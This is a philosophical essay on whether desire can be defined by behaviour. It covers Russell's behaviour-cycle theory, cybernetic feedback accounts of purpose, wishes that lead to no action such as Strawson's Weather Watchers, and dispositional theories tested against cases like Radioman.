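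Even if Russell could sort searches into the right classes, his theory would misdescribe anyone who usually fails. Griffin imagines a police force that only occasionally catches a criminal. Its activities tend to end with the criminal's escape, so the repaired theory implies that the police want criminals to escape. That may be true in some places, but it is too cynical a view of every ineffective force. We could avoid this result by choosing a narrower class in which arrests predominate, but if we may pick the class to suit the answer, we can assign almost any purpose to almost any behaviour. No choice of class will help with people who have searched for the elixir of life or tried to build a perpetual motion machine, since none of them has ever succeeded.

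### When one search interrupts another

Russell's other defence is that the punch and the fall were interruptions. Griffin thinks that, of the interruptions Russell allows, only death is clear enough to use. Even death has to be listed as an exception, because it brings such a long rest that every living thing would otherwise count as constantly desiring it.

Accidents are less clear. When a bottle slips from my hand and smashes, my desire for a drink is frustrated, but my hand and the bottle could have moved in the same way if I had let go on purpose. We ordinarily call the smash an accident because we already know that I wanted a drink, but Russell has to recognise the accident before he can know this. Nor does his definition suit the psychoanalysts who inspired it. An analyst who thought that Russell's fall into the cellar was no accident would look for a further purpose, such as avoiding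 a stressful appointment that afternoon, rather than conclude that he had wanted to fall. If the fall made Russell miss several appointments, we could not tell which one he had wanted to miss from the fact that the fall ended his walk.

The worst difficulties arise when one cycle interrupts another. Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), said this possibility made Russell's definition "wholly unusable". We identify a cycle by how it ends when nothing interrupts it, so we first have to know whether another cycle has interrupted it. Kenny thought we would then have to identify the interrupting cycle in the same way, and so on without end. Griffin thinks this asks too much, because we need only notice that something new has begun, without knowing where it will lead.

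In practice, we often cannot notice that one search has given way to another. Griffin describes someone who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left and eats an apple instead. The search for a banana has become a search for an apple, but this looks like a plain case of wanting an apple, since the movements would have been the same up to the last moment if an apple had been the aim from the start. We naturally want to add that the person would have taken a banana if there had been one. Griffin thinks that Russell could not have accepted this, because after 1918 Russell wanted to explain the mind by what actually happens rather than by what might have happened.

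Another of Griffin's examples shows that counting similar cases does not help. I set out to do 75 push-ups, but every time pain and exhaustion make me stop at 50. On the repaired theory, my purpose was always to do 50. A coach who saw only the push-ups could not tell me from someone who aims for 50 and succeeds. Similarly, many students mean to study but regularly go to parties or sleep instead.

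Sometimes one activity leads to the next. A couple have dinner, flirt, go home, have sex, smoke a cigarette and fall asleep. If the sleep is the rest that follows a completed cycle, everything before it seems to have come from a desire for a cigarette. Each event in the evening helps to bring about the next, so Russell could not find where one cycle stops and another starts by looking for a break in the chain of causes. Periods of rest do not reliably separate cycles either, since a creature on a long hunt may rest in order to carry on, and one with an exciting life may go straight from one success to the next pursuit.

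Russell's theory allows for feelings as well as movements, so we might tell searches apart by the discomfort that starts each one, with a new cycle beginning when a new discomfort takes over. But a hungry animal probably stops feeling hungry while a predator is chasing it. When the hunger returns, it seems to be a new sensation, so the animal would be starting a new search instead of resuming the old one. Wanting a banana would also have to feel different enough from wanting an apple for us to recognise when one replaced the other, which Griffin finds incredible. He adds a point from the *Blue Book*. If "wanting an apple" were just the name of a certain feeling, learning what it meant would not help anyone understand "wanting a banana". But someone who understands the first phrase and knows what a banana is already understands the second.

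Mental images would make it easier to distinguish a desire for apples from a desire for bananas. Griffin considers a theory in which an image of something absent starts the search and the arrival of the thing ends it. Such a theory would be close to the common-sense view that Russell set out to replace, and it still fails to distinguish what someone wants from what stops him. Suppose the thought of a policeman makes a man hide in the shadows, put on a disguise and drive through red lights, until a real policeman appears and he stops. The policeman matches the image and ends the behaviour, but the man did not want to be arrested.

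Najjar defended Russell in *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire*, almost thirty years before Griffin wrote. Critics had variously called the theory incoherent or circular, said that it explains needs but no other desires, and thought it too behaviourist. Najjar thinks they are all mistaken and says they have ignored Russell's neutral monism, the doctrine that mind and matter are both made of a more basic stuff that is itself neither mental nor physical. This seems a good answer to the complaint that Russell mixes feelings with behaviour, because a neutral monist can consistently include a pang of hunger and a movement of the legs in the same causal account.

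It is harder to see how neutral monism could help with the banana. Griffin takes the doctrine into account and presents the problem as one for neutral monists in particular. They have to separate intended from unintended results without presupposing intentions, and they cannot do this just by saying that everything is made of one kind of stuff. Najjar calls Russell's model "simplistic and incomplete", and his more modest claim, that it suits animals and simple human desires, is easier to defend. A dog's searches for food are less varied than a person's, and it is easier to see how they usually end.

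### Steering towards a goal

In many of these examples, we could have got a fair idea of what someone wanted by watching how they went about it instead of waiting for the end. A man who wants an apple will reach to the left if someone moves the fruit bowl to the left, but he doesn't move to meet the fist. In the 1940s several scientists tried to define purpose by this sort of correction.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed the best-known definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of a wartime attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Like Russell, the three men wanted to study purpose from outside, by looking at what goes into an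 object and what comes out. They left its internal structure to a different kind of study.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' central idea was negative feedback. *The Things We Do* uses a flush toilet as its first example of feedback. After a flush, the float in the tank drops and opens a valve. Water comes in and lifts the float, which closes the valve, so the water already let in limits how much more can enter. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such behaviour as controlled by "the margin of error" between where an object is and a particular goal. They reserved the word "teleological", an old term for explanation by purposes, for behaviour of this kind.

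They held that not all machines are purposeful in their sense. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock serves its owner's purpose but does not work towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can just as well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it uses signals from a ship to correct its own course. This does not require the future to act on the past, because the ship is already there and its signals reach the torpedo before it turns.

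This definition handles accidents and failures much better than Russell's. Someone who falls into a coal-cellar while looking for a dog was not steering towards the cellar. An incompetent police force may still set off after every robber and change direction whenever he does. Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss a machine that follows a moving light but overcorrects. It swings too far one way, receives a stronger signal that sends it too far the other way, and misses the light by more and more. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more wildly as it gets closer, and the water spills. Neither reaches the goal, but the direction of the corrections still gives us some idea of what it was.

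Not all purposeful behaviour includes corrections. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but shortly afterwards they allow for purposeful behaviour without it. They can reconcile the two claims by saying that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal only "at some time", such as when the snake first sees the frog. In that case, someone who watches only the strike will see no corrections. Corrections also won't distinguish someone seeking a banana from someone seeking an apple if both fruits are normally in the same bowl. My first fifty push-ups are the same whether I am aiming for fifty or seventy-five.

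*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with some other object or event. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) complains that the essay never defines "correlation" and takes it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. The essay also counts any change in an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object would be behaving if the things around it moved. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their essay.

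Taylor's point about correlation matters because almost any movement ends with the moving thing in some definite relation to something else. When the man who wanted an apple is doubled up on the floor, he is in a definite spatial relation to the fist that hit him. Rosenblueth and colleagues can reply that he did not correct his course towards the fist, so feedback identifies the goal. But they define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so we have to choose a final state before we can call any difference from it an error.

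That need not make the choice arbitrary. If we think that a torpedo is after a certain ship, we can move the ship and see whether the torpedo turns, then move a buoy and check that the torpedo does not. Russell's observer has to wait for a search to end, but this test can support or undermine a claim about the goal during the search, provided that there is a ship to move.

### Goals that do not exist and goals that compete

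Nora is feeling along a dark shelf for a tin of tea, but her flatmate threw the tin away yesterday. No tin is there to send her signals, and her search cannot end with her hand closing on it. Yet she is plainly looking for tea. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler discusses this difficulty of the missing goal in *Thoughts on teleology* (1959). It is more serious than the problem of the overshooting machine, because the light that the machine misses is real. The difficulty also arises when someone seeks the elixir of life, which has never existed and so cannot send signals.

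One way to answer is to look at other occasions when similar behaviour succeeded. Nora, for instance, has often felt along that shelf and found the tin. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite and the American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed this approach by describing patterns of success. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains the two features these theories rely on. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have stopped it. We can say, without using the word "goal", that a falcon can catch its prey from many parts of a field and that it changes course if the prey moves or something gets in its way.

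Theories of this kind can handle Nora's missing tin because she has found other tins. But they depend on observing when "similar behavior has taken place in the past", a phrase Tugby quotes from Scheffler's 1963 book. We must then ask again which behaviour is similar, and goals that nobody has reached are left out. Even steady behaviour can mislead us. Douglas Ehring gives the example of a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and only wounds the animals it means to kill. If it wounds them from every angle and despite every obstacle, wounding would be its goal on this account.

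Scheffler noticed that if Braithwaite dropped the requirement of actual success, he would have too many goals to choose from. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing emerges. The crouch fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. If a mouse had appeared and the cat had chased it, we would have had some evidence of the cat's goal, but here there is no chase and no ending. This is a problem even for Najjar's more modest claim on Russell's behalf, since a cat waiting for a mouse is about as simple as cases of animal desire get.

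A goal can also be uncertain when somebody reaches it. Baumann mentions a man who may go to the theatre for the staging or for the literary quality of the plays. On most nights he gets both, so his behaviour until he takes his seat, and his contentment afterwards, may be the same in either case. We might learn more by offering him a fine play badly staged, but then we would be asking what he would do in a situation that has not arisen.

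We could also try to identify the cat's goal by what it would have gone after, but this test shows what would attract the cat, which is not always what it is waiting for. The cat would have gone after a mouse if one had come out, but Scheffler observed that it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it was not crouching there for cream. The test can also miss what the cat is waiting for. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner would have offered it some salmon just as the mouse emerged, and the cat would have ignored the mouse even though it had been waiting for one.

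We can try to exclude the salmon by saying that the cat would catch a mouse if there were no obstacles. Then we need to know what counts as an obstacle, and we cannot list everything that might get between a cat and a mouse. If an obstacle is anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, we have said only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of any cat, whatever it is after. Russell had much the same trouble with accidents, because he could exclude the punch as an interruption only if he already knew what it had interrupted.

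A different reply to the missing goal begins with what the creature or machine senses. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs, not around effects in the outside world as an observer would describe them. For example, we think of a flush toilet as filling its tank, but the valve responds to the position of the float. If someone holds the float up, the water stops with the tank half empty. As with the punch in the stomach, the activity ends without the result we assumed it was for.

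On this approach, a goal no longer has to send any signals. Suppose we set a thermostat to thirty degrees in a house where the boiler can never heat the rooms above twenty. The heating stays on because the thermostat senses a temperature below the one on the dial, even if no room is ever at thirty degrees. But from outside we would see only a boiler that never switches off. Every setting above twenty would produce the same behaviour, so we would have to look at the dial to find out which temperature was the goal.

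Some philosophers have proposed something similar for goals in general. On their view, a system has a goal because something inside it represents that goal, whether or not the system ever reaches it. If the cat has a mouse in mind, it is waiting for a mouse, even if nothing comes out of the hole and even if cream would also have pleased it. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally represent anything. That is a good reason not to explain every thermostat this way, but a much weaker one for a cat, and no reason for Nora and her missing tin. The drawback of this view is that the crouching alone no longer settles what the cat wants, and someone watching from across the room may have no way to find out.

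## What of wishes that lead to no action?

The cat at the mousehole is at least crouching, but a woman who wishes it had not rained on her wedding day last June need not be doing anything about it, and nothing she could do would help. Russell acknowledged such "impractical wishes" in "Behaviourism and Knowledge", the notes he made in prison in 1918, three years before he published his definition. He wrote that they "suggest no activity directed towards their realization" and "seem a difficulty for behaviourism". Griffin, who quotes the notes, thinks Russell was too much of an empiricist to dismiss these wishes for the sake of doctrinal purity.

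Russell's wording leaves room for an impractical wish to affect what someone does. The bride may sigh over the photographs and complain to her friends about the mud. But sighing and complaining do not tend to bring about a dry wedding day, so they are not a behaviour-cycle with that purpose. If we still treat the complaining as a cycle, its purpose is whatever ends it, which may be a friend changing the subject. Her friends can easily tell from her complaints what she wishes, but only because they understand the words.

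The same notes mention a second difficulty, purely abstract knowledge. Russell hoped to define knowledge as well as desire by behaviour, because people who watch an animal say that it "knows" things as readily as they say that it "desires" them. A hungry dog that knows where its bowl is will walk straight there, and one that doesn't will have to search. But someone who knows that pi is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers exactly equals it, measures a round table for a tablecloth the same way as a neighbour who has never heard of the proof. She could state the fact if asked, but so could a child who had memorised the sentence without understanding it.

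Someone who wishes that pi were rational is in a similar position. Her wish is about something definite, but we couldn't learn what it is from anything she does with tables. Griffin suggests that Russell considered knowledge and desire together because both are propositional, meaning that a sentence can express what we know or what we want. Russell kept his doubts about knowledge for years. The Bryn Mawr college newspaper reported him as saying in a December 1927 lecture, "I believe there is more in knowledge than behaviourism."

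### Desires too large to achieve

The 1921 lecture comes closest to an answer in its passage on desires too large for our own efforts. Besides universal admiration, Russell mentions wanting our work to be the wonder of the age, and wanting the universe to bring happiness to everyone in the end, though to our enemies only after they have repented and suffered. He adds that people with enough power usually imprison or kill anyone who casts doubt on their excellence or the universe's. So if someone makes do with believing that the universe is as he wishes, an observer may be able to see the wish in how he treats doubters, even though he can do nothing about the universe.

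This covers some impractical wishes, but many people never come to hold the comforting belief. A widow may long for her husband without ever managing to believe that he is alive. Someone who wishes pi were rational, but has followed the proof that it isn't, cannot console herself by believing that it is.

Even where the belief does come, Russell's definition gives an odd account of it. Suppose a novelist wants his book to be the wonder of the age, comes to believe that it is, and stops fretting. The belief ended his restlessness, so by the definition he desired the belief. Russell wanted to say that the novelist first desired admiration and accepted the belief as a substitute, and he could reply that such beliefs never quite remove the original discomfort. But if the book became the wonder of the age, the novelist would settle down only when he heard the news, so a belief would quiet him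 in that case too. It is hard to see how the definition could distinguish wanting the world to be a certain way from wanting to think that it is.

Elsewhere in the lecture, Russell writes as though a desire could exist without any behaviour. When he discusses the impulses that civilised people hold back, he refers to "the actions to which a desire would otherwise lead". This implies that the desire is present while the actions are not, but his definition allows an animal to desire something only while the cycle is in progress. His closing summary also counts nothing as a desire unless it sets off a cycle, so the bride's regret would not be a desire, however bad it felt. Russell had called such wishes a difficulty in 1918, but his 1921 definition excludes them.

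### Reasons for doing nothing

People fail to act on their wishes for several reasons, some much more awkward for a behavioural definition than others. Suppose Nora is visiting a colleague and would like some tea, but he looks busy, so she doesn't ask. She could ask, and her desire not to be a nuisance explains why she doesn't. This shows only that someone can want a thing without moving towards it at the time. A natural reply is that she is ready to say yes if he offers, and many philosophers have tried to repair the definition by appealing to this kind of readiness.

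Wishes about the past are harder to define by behaviour because nobody can offer to fulfil them. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, distinguishes wanting something to have happened from wanting the past to be altered. If Nora's brother was due to land an hour ago, she may want his plane to have landed safely. She cannot affect whether it did, but she can ring the airline. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, lists trying to find out among the typical effects of wanting something, along with talking about it, daydreaming about it and noticing whatever bears on it. Nora will stop ringing once she gets an answer, whether the news is good or bad, so we could tell from her calls alone that she wanted to know what had happened to the plane, but not what she hoped had happened. Someone who wishes that she had never been born, one of Schroeder's examples, already knows that she was, so her wish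 will not lead her to try to find out.

Believing that something is impossible makes trying seem pointless, but people who don't know it is impossible may still try. Someone who had never heard of the proof that pi is irrational might spend years looking for the fraction that equals it, just as people have searched for the elixir of life. But the wish that pi were rational raises a further problem. Milligan's list of desires that no action could fulfil includes wanting to fly like a bird, and we can picture what would fulfil that wish. No possible course of events would fulfil the wish about pi, so we cannot say what the wisher wanted by describing the result that would have satisfied her.

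In other cases, the person could easily act, but acting would spoil what she wants. Roughley's example is a mother who wants her child to apologise without any prompting from her. She could probably get an apology by asking for one, but it would then be prompted. So she says nothing, as would a mother who did not care whether the child apologised. The years she has spent teaching the child manners might be some sign of her wish. Even that kind of evidence is missing in Schroeder's example of someone who wants a committee to decide in his favour regardless of what he does. If he wrote to the committee and his letter swayed the decision, he would not get what he wants.

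Finally, some wishes concern things too remote or abstract for us to influence. Milligan mentions events on other planets, sunshine at some distant date and the basic makeup of the universe. Kepler and the Pythagoreans had strong preferences about the universe and tried to back theirs with demonstrations, but most people with such preferences do nothing about them. Nobody doubts that the mother wants her apology, but we can fairly wonder whether someone who says she wants the sun to shine in ten thousand years really wants anything, or is only entertaining the thought.

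### Wanting a friend to be right

Milligan takes this doubt seriously because he thinks wishes about remote matters offer the best chance of finding a desire with no disposition to act. He grants that "wouldn't it be fun if…" sounds like a report of a desire but often isn't one. To explain why, he calls a desire helpless if we can do nothing to bring about what we want. He calls a helpless desire whimsical if we also see no value in the thing for its own sake and the thing plays no part in our idea of what a good life requires.

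Bereavement shows why Milligan needs both terms. People who have lost someone want that person back and can do nothing to bring it about, but it would be wrong to call their desire whimsical. He thinks bereavement is a poor example of desire without action, because grief perhaps always disposes people to act, however futilely. Rosalind Hursthouse, whom he cites, called such acts "arational". A widow might, for instance, lay a second place at the table without expecting anyone to sit there.

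Milligan needs an example that is clearly a desire and comes with no behaviour. Grief is plainly a case of desire, but it comes with behaviour, and an idle thought about the sun in ten thousand years may come with none but may not be a desire. He therefore takes his example from friendship.

In Milligan's example, Mr X has written a paper arguing that torter, an imaginary substance found on a distant planet, is H2O. His best friend, Mr Y, hopes that X's years of work have paid off. Y wants X not just to become famous for the paper but to deserve the fame by being right. Before reading the paper, Y may have no idea what its being right would involve. Once he has read and understood it, Milligan argues, he must also want torter to be H2O if he really wants X to be right. Y may not care about the chemistry of distant planets for its own sake, but his desire has a "borrowed seriousness" because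 he cares about X. Milligan concludes that we can desire, in the full sense, any state of affairs that we can make sense of.

If Y wants X to be right, Y also wants torter to be H2O, because that is what X's being right consists in. This differs from wanting something and knowing what else will come with it. A patient can want the dentist to take out a tooth, and know that it will hurt, without wanting the pain, because the pain only accompanies the extraction. Y would lose interest in torter if X changed his mind, but Y can still want torter to be H2O until then, just as I can want the bus to come until a friend offers me a lift.

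Milligan also expects the objection that Y must at least be disposed to act out of frustration, as the bereaved are. He replies that Y has no interest of his own in torter, so he has no reason to be frustrated about it and need not spend his evenings gazing at the night sky. This seems right, although Y will surely do something if good news arrives, such as congratulate X and buy him a drink. He would be responding to the news rather than trying to make torter H2O. His response would also make sense if he cared only about X's reputation, so it would not show an observer that Y had wanted the theory to be true.

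### The Weather Watchers

Y, the mother and the bride all act on many other desires. A defender of the behavioural definition could therefore say that we understand their inactive wishes only by analogy with wants that do lead to action. The British philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), tried to rule out this reply by imagining creatures that never act at all. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of these Weather Watchers, who live scattered over the surface of their planet, rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They are intelligent, have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But their bodies make any sort of behaviour impossible, and they are not even disposed to behave.

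Strawson's description includes the word "desires", so it may seem to assume what it is supposed to show, but we can tell the story without that word. A Weather Watcher has spent a grey week thinking about sunshine. Each morning it sees cloud and its spirits sink, and on the eighth day the cloud breaks and it is delighted. Most of us would say it had wanted the sun to come out. Schroeder notes that the argument may also apply to real people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act but not their capacity for pleasure and displeasure.

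Strawson's wider view of the mind makes this verdict unsurprising. He defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, and admits that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". But he thinks a creature can want something while feeling nothing. In one of his examples, Louis is in a dreamless sleep but still likes black olives, much as a compact disc on a shelf is still a recording of a Beethoven quartet when no music is playing. The physical state of Louis's brain makes it true that he likes them. Here Strawson is further from Russell than the Weather Watchers alone would suggest, since Louis has his preference while he is neither doing nor feeling anything.

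If the Weather Watchers have desires, we still need to know what their desires consist in. According to Schroeder, Strawson thinks that pleasure and displeasure are the states of consciousness most closely linked to desire. Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but sees no better reason to think it is a disposition to feel. He points out that if you ask the cleaners at your office door what they want, they may say "To empty your rubbish bin". They want to empty it, although they do not look forward to doing so and have not been suffering at the thought that it is full.

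Roughley therefore imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, which cannot act or feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Following Kenny, he holds that to want something is to have the attitude we express by saying "Let it be the case that…", and he thinks these creatures still have that attitude. They could not have it without beliefs, because wanting something to be so requires some idea of what would count as its being so. Roughley concedes that we might not call what is left "wanting" in the everyday sense.

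His examples show that one of the usual signs of wanting can be missing while another is present, but it doesn't follow that wanting would survive the loss of both. The cleaners empty the bin without feeling pleasure, and the original Weather Watchers are delighted when the sun comes out, though they do nothing. If one Disaffected Weather Watcher's standard is sunshine and its neighbour's is rain, they will differ only in those standards, not in anything they do or feel. It is not obvious why we should say that the first wants sunshine rather than that it merely classifies the weather.

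The original Weather Watchers are already a problem for Russell. Nobody watching them could tell one that wants sunshine from one that wants rain, or either of them from a plant. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* compares their desires to a force that an equal and opposite force always cancels. Such a force might exist, but we would never have any reason to believe in it. That is a good reason not to attribute desires to the next rooted organism we come across. It would show that the Weather Watchers have no desires only if every truth about a mind had to be capable of making a difference to an observer, and Russell did not accept that about toothache.

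### Wanting and wishing

Philosophers who connect desire with action can reply that all these examples are wishes, and that wishes are not desires. The best-known source for this contrast is *Intention* (1957) by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", a line that Schroeder quotes. She distinguished wanting in this sense from idle wishing, and held that a chief mark of an idle wish is that the person does nothing to fulfil it, whether or not he could.

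Everyday English partly supports this contrast. We say "I wish I had never been born", and it would be strange to say "I want never to have been born". But we also say that we want our team to win, that we want the rain to stop and that we want someone back who has died. Roughley observes that sport and the weather are full of things we want but believe we cannot influence. Another of Anscombe's conditions in *Intention* is that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). This does not separate wishing from wanting either. The bride sees a dry wedding as good in several respects, and the bereaved can easily say what would be good about having someone back.

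Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defended a similar contrast in 2017. According to *On Desire 2018 Part 20* (2018), they hold that wishes concern things we cannot change by acting. They therefore draw the line differently from Anscombe. When Nora sits in her colleague's house and does not ask for tea, her wish is idle in Anscombe's sense because she does nothing about it. But she could ask, so Döring and Eker can count it as a desire.

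*On Desire 2018. Part 19* states their condition more exactly. If someone desires a thing, there must be at least one kind of act that she does not believe to be useless for bringing it about. Belief matters here rather than actual power, so a man who thinks that dancing brings rain can desire rain. But a Weather Watcher that has never had the idea of doing anything has no beliefs about whether dancing is useless, so the condition, read literally, does not exclude its desire for sunshine. Döring and Eker can still deny that the Weather Watchers have desires, as they do, because they already hold that a desire is a disposition to act. They give no further reason to accept that view to someone who doubts it because of the Weather Watchers.

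The contrast makes more sense as a way to limit an inquiry. In *The Rational Significance of Desire*, Archer (2013) sets helpless desires aside because he is interested in the kind of desire that can help to produce an intentional action. He does not say that helpless desires are not desires. He thinks Strawson's reasons for separating desire from dispositions to act matter only to someone who wants a "more general and promiscuous" account. It is sensible to study only the states that move people to act, and Anscombe had a similar reason to do so, since she was writing about intention.

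Russell could not set them aside in this way, because he wanted to explain what goes on in the mind when we want things. He was already calling the troublesome cases "wishes" in 1918, and he still thought they were a difficulty. The bride, who wishes that it had not rained, differs from her husband, who enjoyed the mud. If behaviour defines desire but not wishing, a behaviourist must still explain that difference, and calling the bride's attitude a wish does not explain it.

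A further problem is that the same attitude may count as a desire one day and not the next. Döring and Eker also hold that we cannot desire what we believe is already so, since we can then do nothing to bring it about. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* objects with an example from Graham Forbes. A woman who wants God to exist at first doubts that he does, then becomes convinced that he does, and later that he doesn't. On Döring and Eker's view, her desire disappears when she starts to believe and comes back when she stops. It seems more likely that she wanted the same thing throughout, just as we would assume that a magnetic field persisted while a broken compass was being replaced.

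The objection applies equally to beliefs about what we can do. Suppose a woman thinks her husband drowned when his ship sank, and she longs for him to be alive. A week later, a hospital along the coast calls to say it has a survivor who cannot remember his name, and she sets off within minutes. If desire requires some act that she does not think useless, she had only a wish until the hospital called. But the call told her only where he might be, and she drove there because of what she had wanted all week.

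## Can a disposition to act take the place of the action?

The woman who drove to the hospital seems to have been ready to go to her husband all week, and to have lacked only somewhere to go. Philosophers call this kind of readiness a disposition. A sugar lump is soluble even in the bowl, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it into tea. If desires are dispositions to act, people can want things while doing nothing about them.

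On the simplest theory of this kind, as Schroeder states it, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Janet, for example, craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and doesn't feel like going to the shops. She isn't trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient, so on this theory she wants one. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to their collection *The Nature of Desire*, call this action-based view the main dogma about desire because people take it for granted in many debates and rarely defend it in detail.

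The theory improves on Russell's definition by covering the dog that is lying still but would get up if someone opened a tin. It also makes interruptions less troublesome, because a disposition need not show itself when something interferes. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall. Similarly, Nora's wish not to be a nuisance can stop her asking her colleague for tea without removing her readiness to ask. And, as Pineda-Oliva (2021) points out in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, we can say of a sleeping man that he wants to visit Canada this summer.

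### The stutterer and the tennis player

The simple theory also gives people desires that they plainly lack. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, so the theory implies that she wants to stutter. The philosopher Michael Smith's version, set out in 1987 and again in 1994, avoids this by defining a desire for something as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The woman's stutter does not depend on any such belief. If she came to think that talking fast made her stutter, she would probably slow down.

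Dennis Stampe devised a harder case, which Schroeder also describes. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, which means missing with both serves and losing the point. The thought makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way. The simple theory implies that she wants to double-fault. Smith's version seems to imply it too, because this time she believes that her action will have that result.

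A defender of Smith could point to the word "whatever". Someone who wanted to lose the point would be ready to use any means she thought of, such as hitting the ball into the net or stepping over the line, while the nervous player is disposed to only one of them. This is a fair reply to Stampe's example, but we can imagine a player with worse nerves. As soon as she thinks of any way to serve a fault, her arm or her foot starts to do it. She is disposed to do whatever she believes will lose her the point, and she dreads all of it. She is like Baumann's climber Abe, whose nerves made him let go of the rope. To exclude her, we would have to say that her belief must guide her towards something she is after, and that is hard to explain without mentioning what she wants.

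### Why belief changes the definition

Once the theory includes belief, it no longer defines desire by behaviour alone. Two men might do the same dance in a dry field, one believing that it brings rain and the other that it keeps rain away. Smith's version plausibly implies that they want opposite things, although their movements are identical. There is also no type of movement that everyone who wants rain is disposed to make, since one person will pray and another will see no point in doing anything. We might try to define belief by behaviour as well, but what a belief leads someone to do depends on what he wants, so an observer would have to work out his beliefs and desires together.

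Pineda-Oliva quotes a similar definition from Robert Stalnaker (1984), that someone desires a thing if he is disposed to do what would generally produce it "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". This gives a sensible answer about Airaksinen's man with a brain tumour, who sends for a medicine man to cure his headache. If the man's beliefs were true, the medicine man's dance would cure him, so he wants a cure, rather than the operation that Russell's definition seemed to imply he unconsciously wanted.

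Pineda-Oliva makes two changes to Stalnaker's definition. First, perceptions and memories, as well as beliefs, can guide action, so the definition can cover a dog that follows the smell of meat. Second, only the states about how to get the desired thing have to be accurate, since a man can find his way to the kitchen while being wrong about the capital of Canada. Pineda-Oliva describes desire, defined this way, as a functional state, one that we identify by what it does in combination with other states of mind. Russell's observer can see only what such a state leads to.

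### Radioman

A different objection is that someone can be guided by his beliefs without wanting anything. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange condition in which he turns on every radio that he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music, the news or anything else. Philosophers now call this character Radioman. Unlike the stutterer, he does what he believes will get the radio on. He therefore meets Smith's condition for wanting radios to be on, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that he wants this.

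Smithies defends their reaction in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He argues that if we want something for its own sake, we have at least some reason to pursue it. Someone who wants to taste gin has some reason to order it, but a much better reason not to drink it if the barman has mixed it with petrol. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, even when doing so has no downside. So he does not want to turn them on, and being disposed to act is not enough for desire.

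Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and seems odd only because he has no further purpose. Other people also do things for no further purpose, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes. He changes the example to a man with an implanted disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, the man turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in traffic noise and starts to sing. We would readily say that he wants noise. Radioman might protest that he detests turning on radios, but Pineda-Oliva compares him to an addict who says she detests the drug while taking it. She wants the drug and also wants not to want it.

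The example of the noisy man shows that we attribute a purpose to people who pursue the same result by varied means. This does not answer Smithies, who could agree that the man has a purpose but deny that it gives him any reason to make a noise. Smithies's argument, however, depends on the premise that wanting something for its own sake always gives us a reason to pursue it. Someone who thinks that desires are only dispositions to act has little reason to accept that premise.

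### A man who wishes he had never been born

In the Bible, Job loses his wealth, his ten children and his health, and curses the day he was born. Suppose he wishes he had never been born, but knows that nobody can change the past. The simple theory implies that he does not desire this, because he is not disposed to do anything that would prevent his birth.

The implications of Smith's version depend on how we read it. There is no action that Job believes would prevent his birth. On a strict reading, he is therefore disposed to do every action he believes would prevent it, just as a shopkeeper who has had no customers has served every one of them. But the same is true of a friend of Job's who is glad to have been born and also thinks that the past is fixed. If this were enough for the wish, both men would have it. To tell them apart, we have to ask what each would do if he believed that some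 action would prevent his birth.

Pineda-Oliva answers that a disposition to act can be enough, as with someone who wants the temperature to drop. She cannot change the weather, but she would try if she came to believe she could. Similarly, if Job came to believe that saying certain words would undo his birth, he might well say them, while his contented friend would keep quiet. Dispositions also distinguish the bride who regrets the rain on her wedding day from her husband, who enjoyed the mud.

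Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, defends the link between desire and action against a different kind of example. A parent may want her daughter to pass an exam on her own. If this desire disposes the parent to act, it seems she must interfere and so prevent what she wants. Wall argues that the problem disappears when we look closely at what such people want and what the theory claims. In the parent's case, the reply might be that she does not believe giving her daughter the answers would lead to her passing unaided, so the theory never implied that she was disposed to give them. She may well be disposed to stop an uncle from helping.

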